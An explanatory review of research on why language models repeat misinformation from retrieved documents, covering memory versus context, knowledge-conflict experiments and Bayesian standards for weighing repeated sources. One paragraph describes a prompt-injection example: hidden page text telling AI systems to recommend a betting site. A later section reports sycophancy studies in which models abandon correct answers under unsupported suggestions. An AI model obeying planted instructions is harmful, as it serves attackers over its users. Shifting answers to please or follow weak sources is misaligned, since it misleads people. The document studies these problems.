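# Why language models are susceptible to misinformation in their inputs: bias toward memorised, popular and majority-supported claims

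## Where a model's claims come from: training, supplied documents and conflicts between them

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, draws on two sources of information. The first is what it learned in training, from a vast body of text that its developers collected months or years earlier. The second is the text it receives when it is used, including the user's question, the conversation so far and, increasingly, web pages fetched by a search engine. Either source can contain misinformation, which here means false claims, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Since about 2021, researchers have run experiments to find out which claims models give in their answers, and why, when the two sources disagree or the fetched pages contradict one another.

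### How training leaves facts in a model

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually came next more probable. The model can learn facts this way. "Budapest" usually follows "The capital of Hungary is", so a model trained on enough such text will finish the sentence the same way. This example comes from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). Parametric memory, or memory for short, is what a model can state from training alone. Context is the text the model receives when it is asked a question, including any documents that a search has supplied.

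What a model memorises in training can go out of date. The rest of this section uses another example from Fouilhé and colleagues: Argentina's men were football's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training text stops in 2025 will keep answering "Argentina" when asked who the champions are, unless something in its context corrects it.

Models retain facts that appear often in the training text better than rare ones, and Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this process in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*. They took half-trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data and intermediate stages are public, and added short passages about things that do not exist, such as a fortieth government of Mars, to the training text. After every training step they measured how probable the model made the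 key phrase of each passage. The probability jumped just after the passage appeared, then fell as training continued on other text. When the passage came back 100 steps later, the probability rose again from what remained of the previous gain, and over ten appearances the gains accumulated. On this account, a common fact reappears before the model has lost the previous gain, while a rare fact mostly doesn't.

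In one experiment, a model trained on fictional passages learned their content. Training rewards prediction, so it reinforces a widely repeated falsehood as much as an equally widespread truth. Identical copies of the passages raised the probability of the fictional content more than paraphrases did, but that gain faded faster, so varying the wording made little difference by the end of the run.

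In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern over a whole training run. For 1,197 facts in twelve languages, they counted the training documents that mention both parts of the fact, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of that count had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance of correct recall. Larger models do better, but a gap between common and rare knowledge remains. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list real scholarly works on 24 topics. The largest model whose size they knew, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works in the index they used. They suggest that a model must store more facts than it has separate room for, so the traces overlap and interfere.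 A frequent fact leaves a trace strong enough to stand out, and a larger model has less interference. This explanation fits the data, but a study without control over the training text can do little more to establish it.

### How search puts documents in front of a model

Retraining a model every time the world changes would be very expensive. The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step places documents in the model's context before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name.

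Before any question arrived, they cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that works rather like an address. Now suppose a user asks, "Who are the men's football world champions?" A second network turns the question into a vector of the same kind. The search program ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the question's and keeps the top five or ten. It then joins each of these to the question, and the language model works out how probable each possible answer is, given that passage. In the simpler of their two versions the system combines the results like this:

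P(answer | question) ≈ sum over passages of P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Each passage adds to the probability of the answer it supports, in proportion to how well the passage matches the question. If five passages match equally well and support their answers equally clearly, an answer supported by four of them will be more probable than an answer supported by one, only because more passages support it. This happens even if all four copy the same source.

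Many later systems drop the formula and put all the retrieved passages into the context together, as Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) did in the experiments in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*. The model then determines how much each passage counts without an explicit rule, and experimenters have to infer this from its answers.

Supplied documents can determine a model's answer. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named the right person about 70% of the time when given Wikipedia from the right year, but only 12% or 4% of the time when given Wikipedia from the wrong year, depending on the direction of the mismatch. The system also used what it had memorised in training. On one standard set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

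Commercial search assistants work in the same way, but with an index the size of the web. Google tells website owners that AI Overviews and AI Mode, which generate answers in its search engine, use its ordinary search index and ranking systems. They may run several related searches for one question, which Google calls "query fan-out". A page with false claims can affect the answer this way only if it is in the index and ranks well for at least one of those searches.

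### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between a model's memory and a document, or between two documents. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) adds a third kind, contradictions within the model's memory. The World Cup question can illustrate all three.

Suppose a model trained on text up to 2025 has memorised that Argentina holds the World Cup, and a search returns a report that Spain won the 2026 final. The report is a contrary document, one whose claim contradicts the model's memory (some papers write "counter-memory"). Here the document is right. If a newer model has memorised that Spain holds the title, and the search returns a fabricated report that Argentina kept it, the conflict has the same form but the model's memory is right. Xu and colleagues call the first case temporal misalignment and the second misinformation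 pollution. They argue that proposed remedies work against each other because their designers did not separate the two. Training a model to follow its documents fixes the first case but makes the second worse.

**Conflicts between documents.** The search returns a 2023 profile of "the reigning champions, Argentina" along with the 2026 match report. They conflict because the profile is old, not because either writer made a mistake. *CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers three causes of conflict: false information, change over time, and words with more than one meaning. For example, a page that names Australia as world champions may be about cricket. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists six types of conflict, including differences in perspective and in level of detail. Disagreement among pages is therefore weak evidence that any of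 them is false.

A model can contradict itself even when it has no documents to read. It might answer "Argentina" to "Who are the world champions?" and "France", the winners in 2018, to "Which country holds the World Cup?" *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces such cases mainly to contradictions in the training data. Xu and colleagues also point to the random choice of each next word and to later edits to a model's parameters. Asking the same question in another language can also change the answer.

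This last kind complicates the study of the other two, because a model may not have a single remembered answer to a question. Experimenters usually ask each question first without documents and treat the reply as what the model remembers. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also showed each model its own earlier statement as a document, asked again, and discarded the questions on which the answer changed. Their results therefore describe firm memories and may overstate how hard it is to change weak ones.

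### The memorisation ratio

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) supplied the field's usual yardstick in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took passages from which a model had answered correctly, replaced the answer with another name and asked again. In one altered passage the United States declares war in 1917 on Taiwan, where the original had Germany. They then sorted the replies into the original answer, the substitute and anything else. The memorisation ratio uses only the first two groups:

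memorisation ratio = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

Here f_m is the number of answers that follow memory and f_c is the number that follow the contrary document. If 60 answers follow memory and 40 follow the contrary document, the ratio is 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that every answer followed memory, and 0 means that every answer followed the document. The ratio does not measure accuracy, so 0.6 is a poor result if the documents are genuine reports of the 2026 final and the memory is out of date, but a middling one if the documents are hoaxes.

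The formula leaves out replies that fall in neither group. Xie and colleagues let models choose between the memory answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain". Suppose one model gives 60 memory answers and 40 contrary ones in 100 questions, while another gives 6 and 4 and marks the other 90 "Uncertain". Both score 0.6, but the first repeats the document's claim ten times as often, and that frequency is what matters for misinformation. The share of replies left out depends on the set-up. When Xie and colleagues supplied only irrelevant passages, the 2023 version of ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" in 72 to 84% of cases, but when they included a passage for each side it did so in under 5%.

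*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) gives another reason to interpret low ratios carefully. Some come from questions the model could not have answered from memory, so following the document doesn't override a memorised answer. Fouilhé and colleagues saw this in small models, which almost never relied on memory about who wrote a book because they could not name the author without a document either. They also found that rewording the question could change a model's reliance on memory by tens of percentage points. Comparing ratios across papers is therefore risky, because a ratio depends on the documents and the wording of the question as well as the model.

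### Three tendencies and their borrowed names

Three tendencies recur in this research, though not in every model:

- When documents on both sides are present, models tend to prefer the one that agrees with their memory (confirmation bias).
- They hold to memory more firmly on popular subjects, where popularity means how much attention a subject gets, usually measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, as in the PopQA question set.
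- They tend to side with the answer that more sources support (the majority effect).

Xie and colleagues reported that models from 2023 favoured memorised, popular and majority-supported claims. Jin and colleagues described similar patterns using terms from psychology. They called a preference for common knowledge "availability bias", and used "Dunning-Kruger effect" for ChatGPT's tendency to keep to wrong memories more often than to right ones.

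Terms such as "confirmation bias" describe a model's behaviour. In people, confirmation bias covers how they look for, interpret and remember evidence, but the experiments only count a model's answers. Those counts are not enough to establish that a model reasons as people do or has a belief to defend. There could be a simpler explanation, in which training has already made the word "Argentina" probable and a document containing "Argentina" adds to that probability.

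### False claims and hidden instructions

A web page can also mislead a model without making any false claim. Suppose one of the pages about the World Cup contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to ignore the other pages and recommend a certain betting site. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the model complies, it has treated text from a document as if it were a request from the user.

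With the fabricated match report, the problem is how much weight the model gave the report as evidence. This needs a different fix, because a model that ignored every instruction inside a document could still repeat the hoax, and one that judged sources very well could still follow an instruction to recommend the betting site. The two problems can overlap in practice. Xu and colleagues list prompt injection among the ways attackers feed misinformation to models, and a hidden line can instruct the model to answer "Argentina". But an experiment with such a page measures how often models follow planted instructions, not how readily they accept false claims.

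## How much memory and repetition should count: the theory of weighing evidence

The three tendencies can be reasonable. A careful reader also trusts her memory, especially on subjects she knows well, and is more likely to believe a claim when sources agree on it. The tendencies cause errors when memory or agreement gets more weight than it deserves, so judging the experiments requires a standard for how much weight each should get. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability.

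### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Take a reader who remembers that Argentina holds the World Cup (claim A) and then finds a report that Spain does (claim B). Suppose for simplicity that one of the two must be true. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds of B after the report = odds of B before × P(report | B) / P(report | A)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if B is true than if A is true. Suppose the reader, going by memory, thinks A is four times as likely as B, and reporters are right 75% of the time on questions like this. A report of B is then three times as likely if B is true (75% against 25%). The odds of B rise from 1/4 to 3/4, which is a probability of 3/7, or 43%. The reader should still think Argentina is more likely, but with 57% confidence rather than 80%.

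A second report, from someone who gathered the information separately, multiplies the odds by three again, to 9/4 (69%). A reprint of the first report has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio for a second report has to take the first as given, and a newspaper that reprints whatever its news agency sends will print the same words whether the story is true or false.

| Reports of B | Probability of B if all are independent | Probability of B if all copy one report |
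|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 43% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 43% |

A reader who mistakes ten copies of one report for ten independent reports becomes almost certain of a claim that she should think is slightly more likely to be false than true.

Some copies do carry a little evidence. If an editor makes her own enquiries before reprinting, and so prints 90% of true stories but only 60% of false ones, her reprint has a ratio of 1.5 and raises B from 43% to 53%. The extra evidence comes from her enquiries, so papers that reprint without checking would add none, however many there were.

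### When firm memory is justified

Now suppose the reader finds two equally reliable reports, one for each side. Their ratios cancel, leaving the original odds of 4 to 1. If she has to give a single answer, she should say "Argentina" every time. Her memorisation ratio would be 1, the same as that of a reader who never opened the documents. Siding with memory when the documents are evenly split is therefore not evidence of bias. To detect bias, an experimenter has to vary the strength of the contrary evidence and check whether the answers change when they should.

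One real error is to count the same evidence twice. A model may have learned from an encyclopedia article that Argentina holds the title, and a search may then return the same article. The model's odds of 4 to 1 for Argentina already include that article, so seeing it again should not change them. If the model treats it as new evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise to 12 to 1 (92%). The same mistake can cancel out an independent report for Spain, so that Argentina stays at 80% when it should have fallen to 57%.

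Under the rule, a model should trust its memory more on popular subjects as long as its memory is more accurate there, as it generally is. Suppose its memory is right 95% of the time about famous people and 60% of the time about obscure ones. The starting odds in favour of its memory should then be 19 to 1 for a famous person and 1.5 to 1 for an obscure one. After one contrary report with a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability that the report is right is 14% for the famous person and 67% for the obscure one. The model should therefore reject the report about the famous person but accept an equally good one about the obscure person. Three such reports, if independent, would be enough to overturn its memory of the famous person too.

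This justification fails when the fact has changed. The 2022 final is very well documented, but the question is whether Argentina still holds the title, and a tournament has taken place since. A model that knows the date should lower the odds that Argentina is still champion before it reads any report. Some evidence suggests that models cannot tell a change from a lie. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked language models to judge claims that contradicted facts the models knew. Without any report, phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 5% of legitimate updates and 7% of lies.

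Relying on memory also fails when the popular belief is false. Popularity is a good guide to accuracy on average, but training reinforces repeated falsehoods too, so a model's firm memory of a common misconception can come from something like ten copies of one report.

### Majority votes need independent voters

A model that sides with the majority of its documents is in effect holding a vote among them. The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose there are two possible answers, each voter has the same probability p of choosing the right one, and the voters' errors are independent. For an odd number n of voters,

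P(majority is right) = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If p is above one half, this probability grows with n and approaches 1. Among reporters who are right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of eleven 97%. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse.

Independence is the assumption that is hardest to meet here. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that it fails in arguably every courtroom, because the jurors all see the same evidence. In their model, the truth influences the evidence, and only the evidence influences the votes. They show that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise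 it above that limit. If a thousand newspapers repeat the same agency story and have no other source, and such stories are right 75% of the time, the newspapers are also right 75% of the time.

Voters can fail to be independent without talking to one another. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four meanings of "independent opinions" and argue that the right one depends on what caused the opinions, including shared evidence. Their later review, *Jury Theorems* (2016), describes a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Common misconceptions illustrate it. Once we take the misleading evidence behind a misconception as given, people's remaining errors may well be independent, but most people who have seen that evidence will be wrong. Each voter's probability of being right, p, is then below one half, and adding voters makes a correct majority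 less likely.

### Whether models shift by the right amount

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how models respond to a false claim as its apparent support changes. They suspected that models shift towards almost any claim in their context, and that much of sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe, has little to do with pleasing the user.

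Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to four recent commercial models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). Whenever a model answered correctly, they asked again with one added sentence supporting a wrong option. The sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. The models changed their answers far more often when a credible source backed the wrong option than when the user did. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that it was trying to please the user.

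In a separate test, the added sentence said the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose, as they should under Bayes' rule. Most of these questions have ten options. If a source with accuracy r spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong ones, its endorsement of an option favours that option over any single rival by a likelihood ratio of 9r / (1 − r), which is 2.25, 9 and 81 for the three accuracies. Even the 20% source does better than guessing and deserves some weight. The true ratios are probably lower, because the researchers always promoted a plausible wrong option, and a source's errors would cluster on such options. A model that adopts a wrong answer from a 90% source may still have weighed the evidence correctly. Shapira and colleagues accept this, and judge each change of answer by the support available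 at the time.

The order of influence was not entirely rational, though. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from the user's friend, although nothing in the question suggested that the user knew more.

The models also differed in how readily they changed their answers. The researchers added questions that a model had got wrong, with the user or a source now supporting the right answer, so that half of the suggestions were corrections. Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 accepted users' suggestions too often, while Opus 5 rejected many correct ones. Neither model distinguished an unsupported opinion from a textbook as sharply as one would hope.

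These percentages count changed answers, so they can't be used to judge whether the probability shifted by the right amount. For that, researchers use the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so that a report with a ratio of 3 adds 1.1. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, Shapira and colleagues found that a false claim added 5.59 to the log-odds of the claimed answer when it came from a user and 6.49 when it came from a reliable source. On a question with four options, a shift of 5.59 would be right for a user who is correct about 99% of the time. Some of the "reliable" sources had a stated accuracy of 90%, which justifies a shift of only 3.3.

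In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond to a source's stated accuracy as Bayes' rule requires. They told two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, that a predictor was correct with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. Under Bayes' rule, when the predictor names an option, the log-odds of that option should rise by ln(3r / (1 − r)). The researchers asked each question at least 200 times with and without the prediction to estimate the actual change.

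| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

As a predictor's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct shift in log-odds towards its chosen option grows by 5.89. Qwen's shift grew by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Qwen's shift was about right for the most accurate predictor but much too favourable to the others. A predictor with a stated accuracy of 0% should have ruled out the option it chose, yet it raised that option's share of Qwen's answers from 49% to 79%. Both models moved the right way when a professor thought that the answer was *not* a given option, so they could use negative evidence when it was put in words. But a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved both slightly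 towards the suggested answer.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for following hints regardless of their source, and they produced the effect this way in a toy model. They tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. For current commercial models, the evidence supports the weaker conclusion that they give more weight to sources that look more reliable, but nobody has established that they give the right amount.

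The *BASIL* framework (2025) likewise uses Bayes' rule to separate sycophancy from reasonable changes of mind, without needing to know the true answer. All this work uses the rule as a standard for judging answers, and a model could meet that standard without doing any such calculation internally.

### What the theory cannot supply

The worked example assumed a ratio of 3. Real web pages do not come with such a ratio, and without it the rule loses most of its value. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a test of a program that stores facts for an AI agent and revises them by Bayes' rule. When the program gave every statement the same reliability, it scored 67.1, while a program that just kept the latest value scored 73.5. In another test, with a reliability estimate for each claim, it scored 100 against 67.

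Models can partly tell which news sites are reliable but make little use of this when revising their answers. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then gave them a figure attributed to one of 132 news sites and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of a model's revision correlated at 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When the researchers had the models rate the sites first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with scores based on several published rating systems. Even then, the size of the revisions correlated at only 0.46 with the models' own ratings. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources.

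The other missing quantity is how much the pages depend on each other. A reader who is unsure can allow for this. If there is an even chance that the second report of Spain's win copies the first, its ratio falls from 3 to 1.4, and the probability of B rises to 51% instead of 69%. But someone has to estimate that chance. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to an article at another outlet. They regard this as a lower bound because their sample left out most of the articles in the archive. Most of the links they checked came from news agencies, papers with the same owner and syndicated material, so the fact that two articles appeared at different outlets is weak evidence that they were reported separately.

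Their text-matching program found 92% of reprints with light edits, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A test that looked for new names in the later article caught most of the reworded articles, but only 17% of naturally occurring articles that drew on the same source. Outlets that agree to spread a falsehood without copying one another remain an open problem for these methods.

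## Experiments that set a document against the model's memory

In ordinary use, nobody knows exactly what a model remembers or how reliable its documents are. Researchers therefore deliberately create knowledge conflicts, in which a document contradicts what the model remembers, and count how often the model abandons its remembered answer. The first such experiments seemed to disagree with each other, and much of the later work is an attempt to explain why.

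### Swapped names and fluent documents

Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages in 2021, and models often gave the memorised answer even though it no longer appeared in the text. Chen, Zhang and Choi gave models several passages at once in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022). According to Jin and colleagues, these models instead relied almost exclusively on the passages, as long as the search step was good at finding ones that contained the answer.

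Xie and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the swapped names. In their example, ChatGPT read that "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument" and still named Washington, D.C. when they asked for the capital. The rest of the sentence describes Washington, so a sensible reader would also suspect a mistake.

One study used PopQA questions to compare two kinds of document that contradicted a model's memory. In the first kind, one name was swapped for another. ChatGPT wrote the second kind from scratch, so that the whole passage supported the new answer. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 often gave their memorised answer despite a swapped name, but all eight models in the study mostly followed the passages ChatGPT wrote. Within the Llama2 and Vicuna families, the larger model resisted swapped names more than the smaller one, perhaps because it was better at detecting that the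 passage made no sense.

Experiments with swapped names therefore partly measure how well a model detects a clumsy edit. Hoax writers usually make the whole text consistent, so experiments with fluent documents better show how models handle misinformation.

### How to build a conflict

The procedure that Xie and colleagues used has five steps. Their example question is who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is.

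1. The model answers without any document ("Demis Hassabis") and writes a paragraph of background to support its answer. The researchers discard questions on which it answers "Unknown".
2. They replace the answer with another of the same type ("Jeff Dean") and ask ChatGPT to write a passage supporting it. This is the contrary document.
3. A separate program judges whether each text really supports its answer. The researchers checked 200 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 99% of them.
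4. The model answers again after reading its own paragraph from step 1, and the researchers drop the questions on which it changes its answer (4.7% on PopQA for ChatGPT, 16.6% for Vicuna-33B).
5. The model reads one or more of the documents and chooses between the memory answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain".

These checks cut PopQA's 14,267 questions to about 7,900 for ChatGPT and 3,800 for Vicuna-33B. The models therefore answered different sets of questions, which makes comparisons between them less reliable.

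Without documents, ChatGPT answered 44.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and 44.4% wrongly. In step 2, the researchers used the true answer as the contrary one whenever a model's memory was wrong, so the overall ratios mix cases where the model accepted a falsehood with cases where it corrected a mistake. Some of the falsehoods are extreme. One passage gives Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites a French government website.

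### Documents on one side or both

The table gives memorisation ratios on PopQA for four of the models, all from 2023. In the last three columns, the model read one contrary document and its own paragraph from step 1.

| Model | Two contrary documents | One on each side, random order | Own paragraph first | Contrary document first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% | 46.7% | 40.1% |
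| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 38.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 58.4% | 33.3% | 82.8% |

When every document contradicted a model's remembered answer, the model almost always abandoned that answer. The researchers examined 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a fluent document that contradicted it. In 34 of these, the document was ambiguous, the question was a matter of common sense, or the question's wording strongly suggested the answer. Models therefore kept a remembered answer without one of these explanations even less often than the first column suggests.

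With a document on each side, the ratios rose to between 43% and 65% across the eight models. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the rise alone is weak evidence for it. Under Bayes' rule, a reader given two equally reliable documents, one on each side, should always keep the answer she remembers. By that standard ChatGPT, at 43%, relied too little on its memory.

In a stronger test, the researchers shortened one of ChatGPT's two documents to the bare answer. When they shortened the contrary document, the share of contrary answers fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. When they shortened the paragraph ChatGPT had written from memory, the share of answers matching its memory stayed about the same (42.7% before, 43.9% after). This is good evidence that memory affects how a model uses documents. It is weaker evidence of bias, because ChatGPT had already produced everything in its own paragraph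 from memory, so losing that text should make little difference.

The models' answers also depended on the order of the documents, which is harder to justify. Llama2-7B followed its memory in 33.3% of cases when its own paragraph came first and in 82.8% when the contrary document came first, so its 58.4% in random order is an average of two very different rates. Like Llama2-7B, PaLM2 favoured the later document, while ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one. On a second question set, of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, order made almost no difference to Llama2-7B (84.0% and 86.2%) but still changed PaLM2's rate by 33 points.

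Order had little effect on GPT-4's results. Its figure for random order should lie between the figures for the two fixed orders but doesn't, and the paper reports 61.9% for the same condition elsewhere. Differences of a few points in these experiments therefore mean little.

### A preference for machine-written text

Models may prefer a document for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) paired each question with two passages of about 100 words each, one retrieved from Wikipedia and the other written by a language model in response to the question. They kept only the questions for which exactly one passage led the model to the right answer.

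The models mostly followed the machine-written passage, whether or not it was right. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4 correctly answered only 17.7% of the questions where the Wikipedia passage was the right one. It had answered all of those questions correctly when it read the Wikipedia passage alone.

Confirmation bias could explain the preference for machine-written passages, because a passage that a model writes will often agree with its memory. To test this, the researchers selected the questions for which the model's memory, the Wikipedia passage and the machine-written passage each gave a different answer. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, gave the machine-written passage's answer 67.8% of the time, the Wikipedia passage's 12.9% and its remembered answer 0.9%. The preference was as strong as before, so it does not depend on agreement with memory.

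The researchers found two likely causes of the models' preference for machine-written passages over Wikipedia passages. First, the machine-written passages shared more words with the question. On one question set, the average overlap was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the Wikipedia passages. A passage that repeats the question's wording makes its answer easy to find, while the Wikipedia text often required the model to recognise a synonym or draw an inference. Second, search systems cut articles into fixed-length pieces, so the Wikipedia passages often broke off in the middle of a topic. When the researchers had a model write longer texts and then cut them in the same way, the preference weakened. Among answers that followed one of the two passages, the share that followed the machine-written one fell from 88% to 74% for GPT-3.5 and from 80% to 61% for Llama2-13B.

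Both documents in the experiments by Xie and colleagues were machine-written, so a general preference for machine-written text cannot explain their results. But the model under test wrote the document that agreed with its memory, while ChatGPT wrote the one that contradicted it, so the two usually came from different models. Tan and colleagues found that most models prefer their own passages even more strongly than those of other models. Llama2-13B, for example, followed its own passages 70% of the time and GPT-3.5's 62%. ChatGPT was the only model in the study by Xie and colleagues that had written both documents, and it had the lowest ratio of the eight. This is consistent with authorship contributing to the apparent confirmation bias, though Vicuna-7B, which had written only one of its documents, had a ratio of 46%, not far above ChatGPT's.

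*CONFLICTBANK* removes this difference because one model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the documents on both sides. Su and colleagues tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on facts that the models could answer correctly. All twelve had memorisation ratios below 50% when they saw only a contrary document. The researchers report ratios above 50% for all twelve when a supporting document was also present, so authorship can't be the whole explanation.

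The second result is less well supported than the first. When the contrary document was placed last, the average ratio was 56.4% for Llama2-7B and only 39.0% for Llama2-70B. The paper also reports ratios below 10% for Llama2-70B, which do not fit the general statement.

Many of the documents do not really contradict the model's memory, either. Some describe the future, such as a passage in which Elon Musk runs Google in 2035. A model is right to ignore such a passage when asked about the present. When the researchers added the year, or a description of the person meant, to such questions, Llama-3-70B's ratio fell from 67.5% to 8.3%. The model was already able to use the contrary documents, and it did so when the question called for them.

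In a separate experiment, the researchers weakened the memory of several small models by training them further on text, up to three fifths of which contradicted the original facts. When a third of the text was contradictory, Mistral-7B gave the original answers 37.6% less often. But when the input included a document with the original fact, the models answered as well as before. A correct document can therefore make up for training on contradictory text, at least if no other document disputes it.

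### Wrong memories against right ones

To measure resistance to falsehoods and to corrections separately, Jin and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model's memory was right, then supplied three documents that contradicted that memory. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT kept its wrong memories in 50.7% of cases and its right ones in only 18.1%. The label "Dunning-Kruger effect" refers to this result. If it held generally, documents would mislead models more easily than they correct them.

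Most models in the same study did not show this pattern. Llama2-13B also kept wrong memories more often than right ones, but by a smaller margin (17.5% against 8.5%). The other six, which included FLAN-T5 and Baichuan2 models, kept right memories at least as often as wrong ones. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, ChatGPT's gap shrank to 20 points, and only two other models kept wrong memories more often, both by under 4 points.

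The documents also differed between the two conditions. To contradict a correct memory, ChatGPT invented a false answer and wrote passages to support it. To contradict a wrong memory, the researchers apparently used Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search program. Models in the experiments by Tan and colleagues were much more willing to follow machine-written passages than retrieved ones, and most favoured passages they had written themselves. These preferences alone could make models appear to abandon correct memories easily and keep wrong ones, and the effect would be largest for ChatGPT, which wrote the false passages. Nobody has rerun the experiment with matched documents, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

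The measurement is also a problem. On the questions that ChatGPT had got wrong, its new answers contained on average 63% of the words in the correct answer and 39% of the words in its old one. These figures are hard to reconcile with ChatGPT keeping its old answer half the time. ChatGPT tended to give long answers, and some may have mentioned both the old answer and the correct one.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) keeps the documents more alike. It paired each of 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places with a page that contained the answer. The model read either the original page or the same page with the answer altered. The changes ranged from slight to absurd. A dose might be multiplied by 1.2 or by ten, and Miami might become Fort Lauderdale, an invented city called Marisole, or "Miameme".

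The next table gives their results, which show the opposite. The ratios for *ClashEval* are calculated from the shares of answers that the paper reports.

| Model | Study | Right memories kept | Wrong memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Jin and colleagues | 18% | 51% |
| Llama2-7B | Jin and colleagues | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | Wu and colleagues | 27% | 6% |
| Llama-3 | Wu and colleagues | 28% | 5% |
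| GPT-4o | Wu and colleagues | 35% | 4% |
| Claude Opus | Wu and colleagues | 65% | 4% |

Both studies tested GPT-3.5, possibly in different versions, and got opposite results. The model's apparent tendency to keep wrong memorised answers was therefore probably due to the documents or the scoring rather than a stable trait of the model.

*ClashEval* may exaggerate in the other direction. Absurd alterations are easy to reject, and they occurred only when the model's memory was right. Many of the "wrong memories" that models gave up were also just guesses, because the researchers chose recent news stories that models could not answer questions about properly without the article. But GPT-4o's results are still worrying, because it gave the page's answer 61% of the time when it knew the right answer and the page was wrong.

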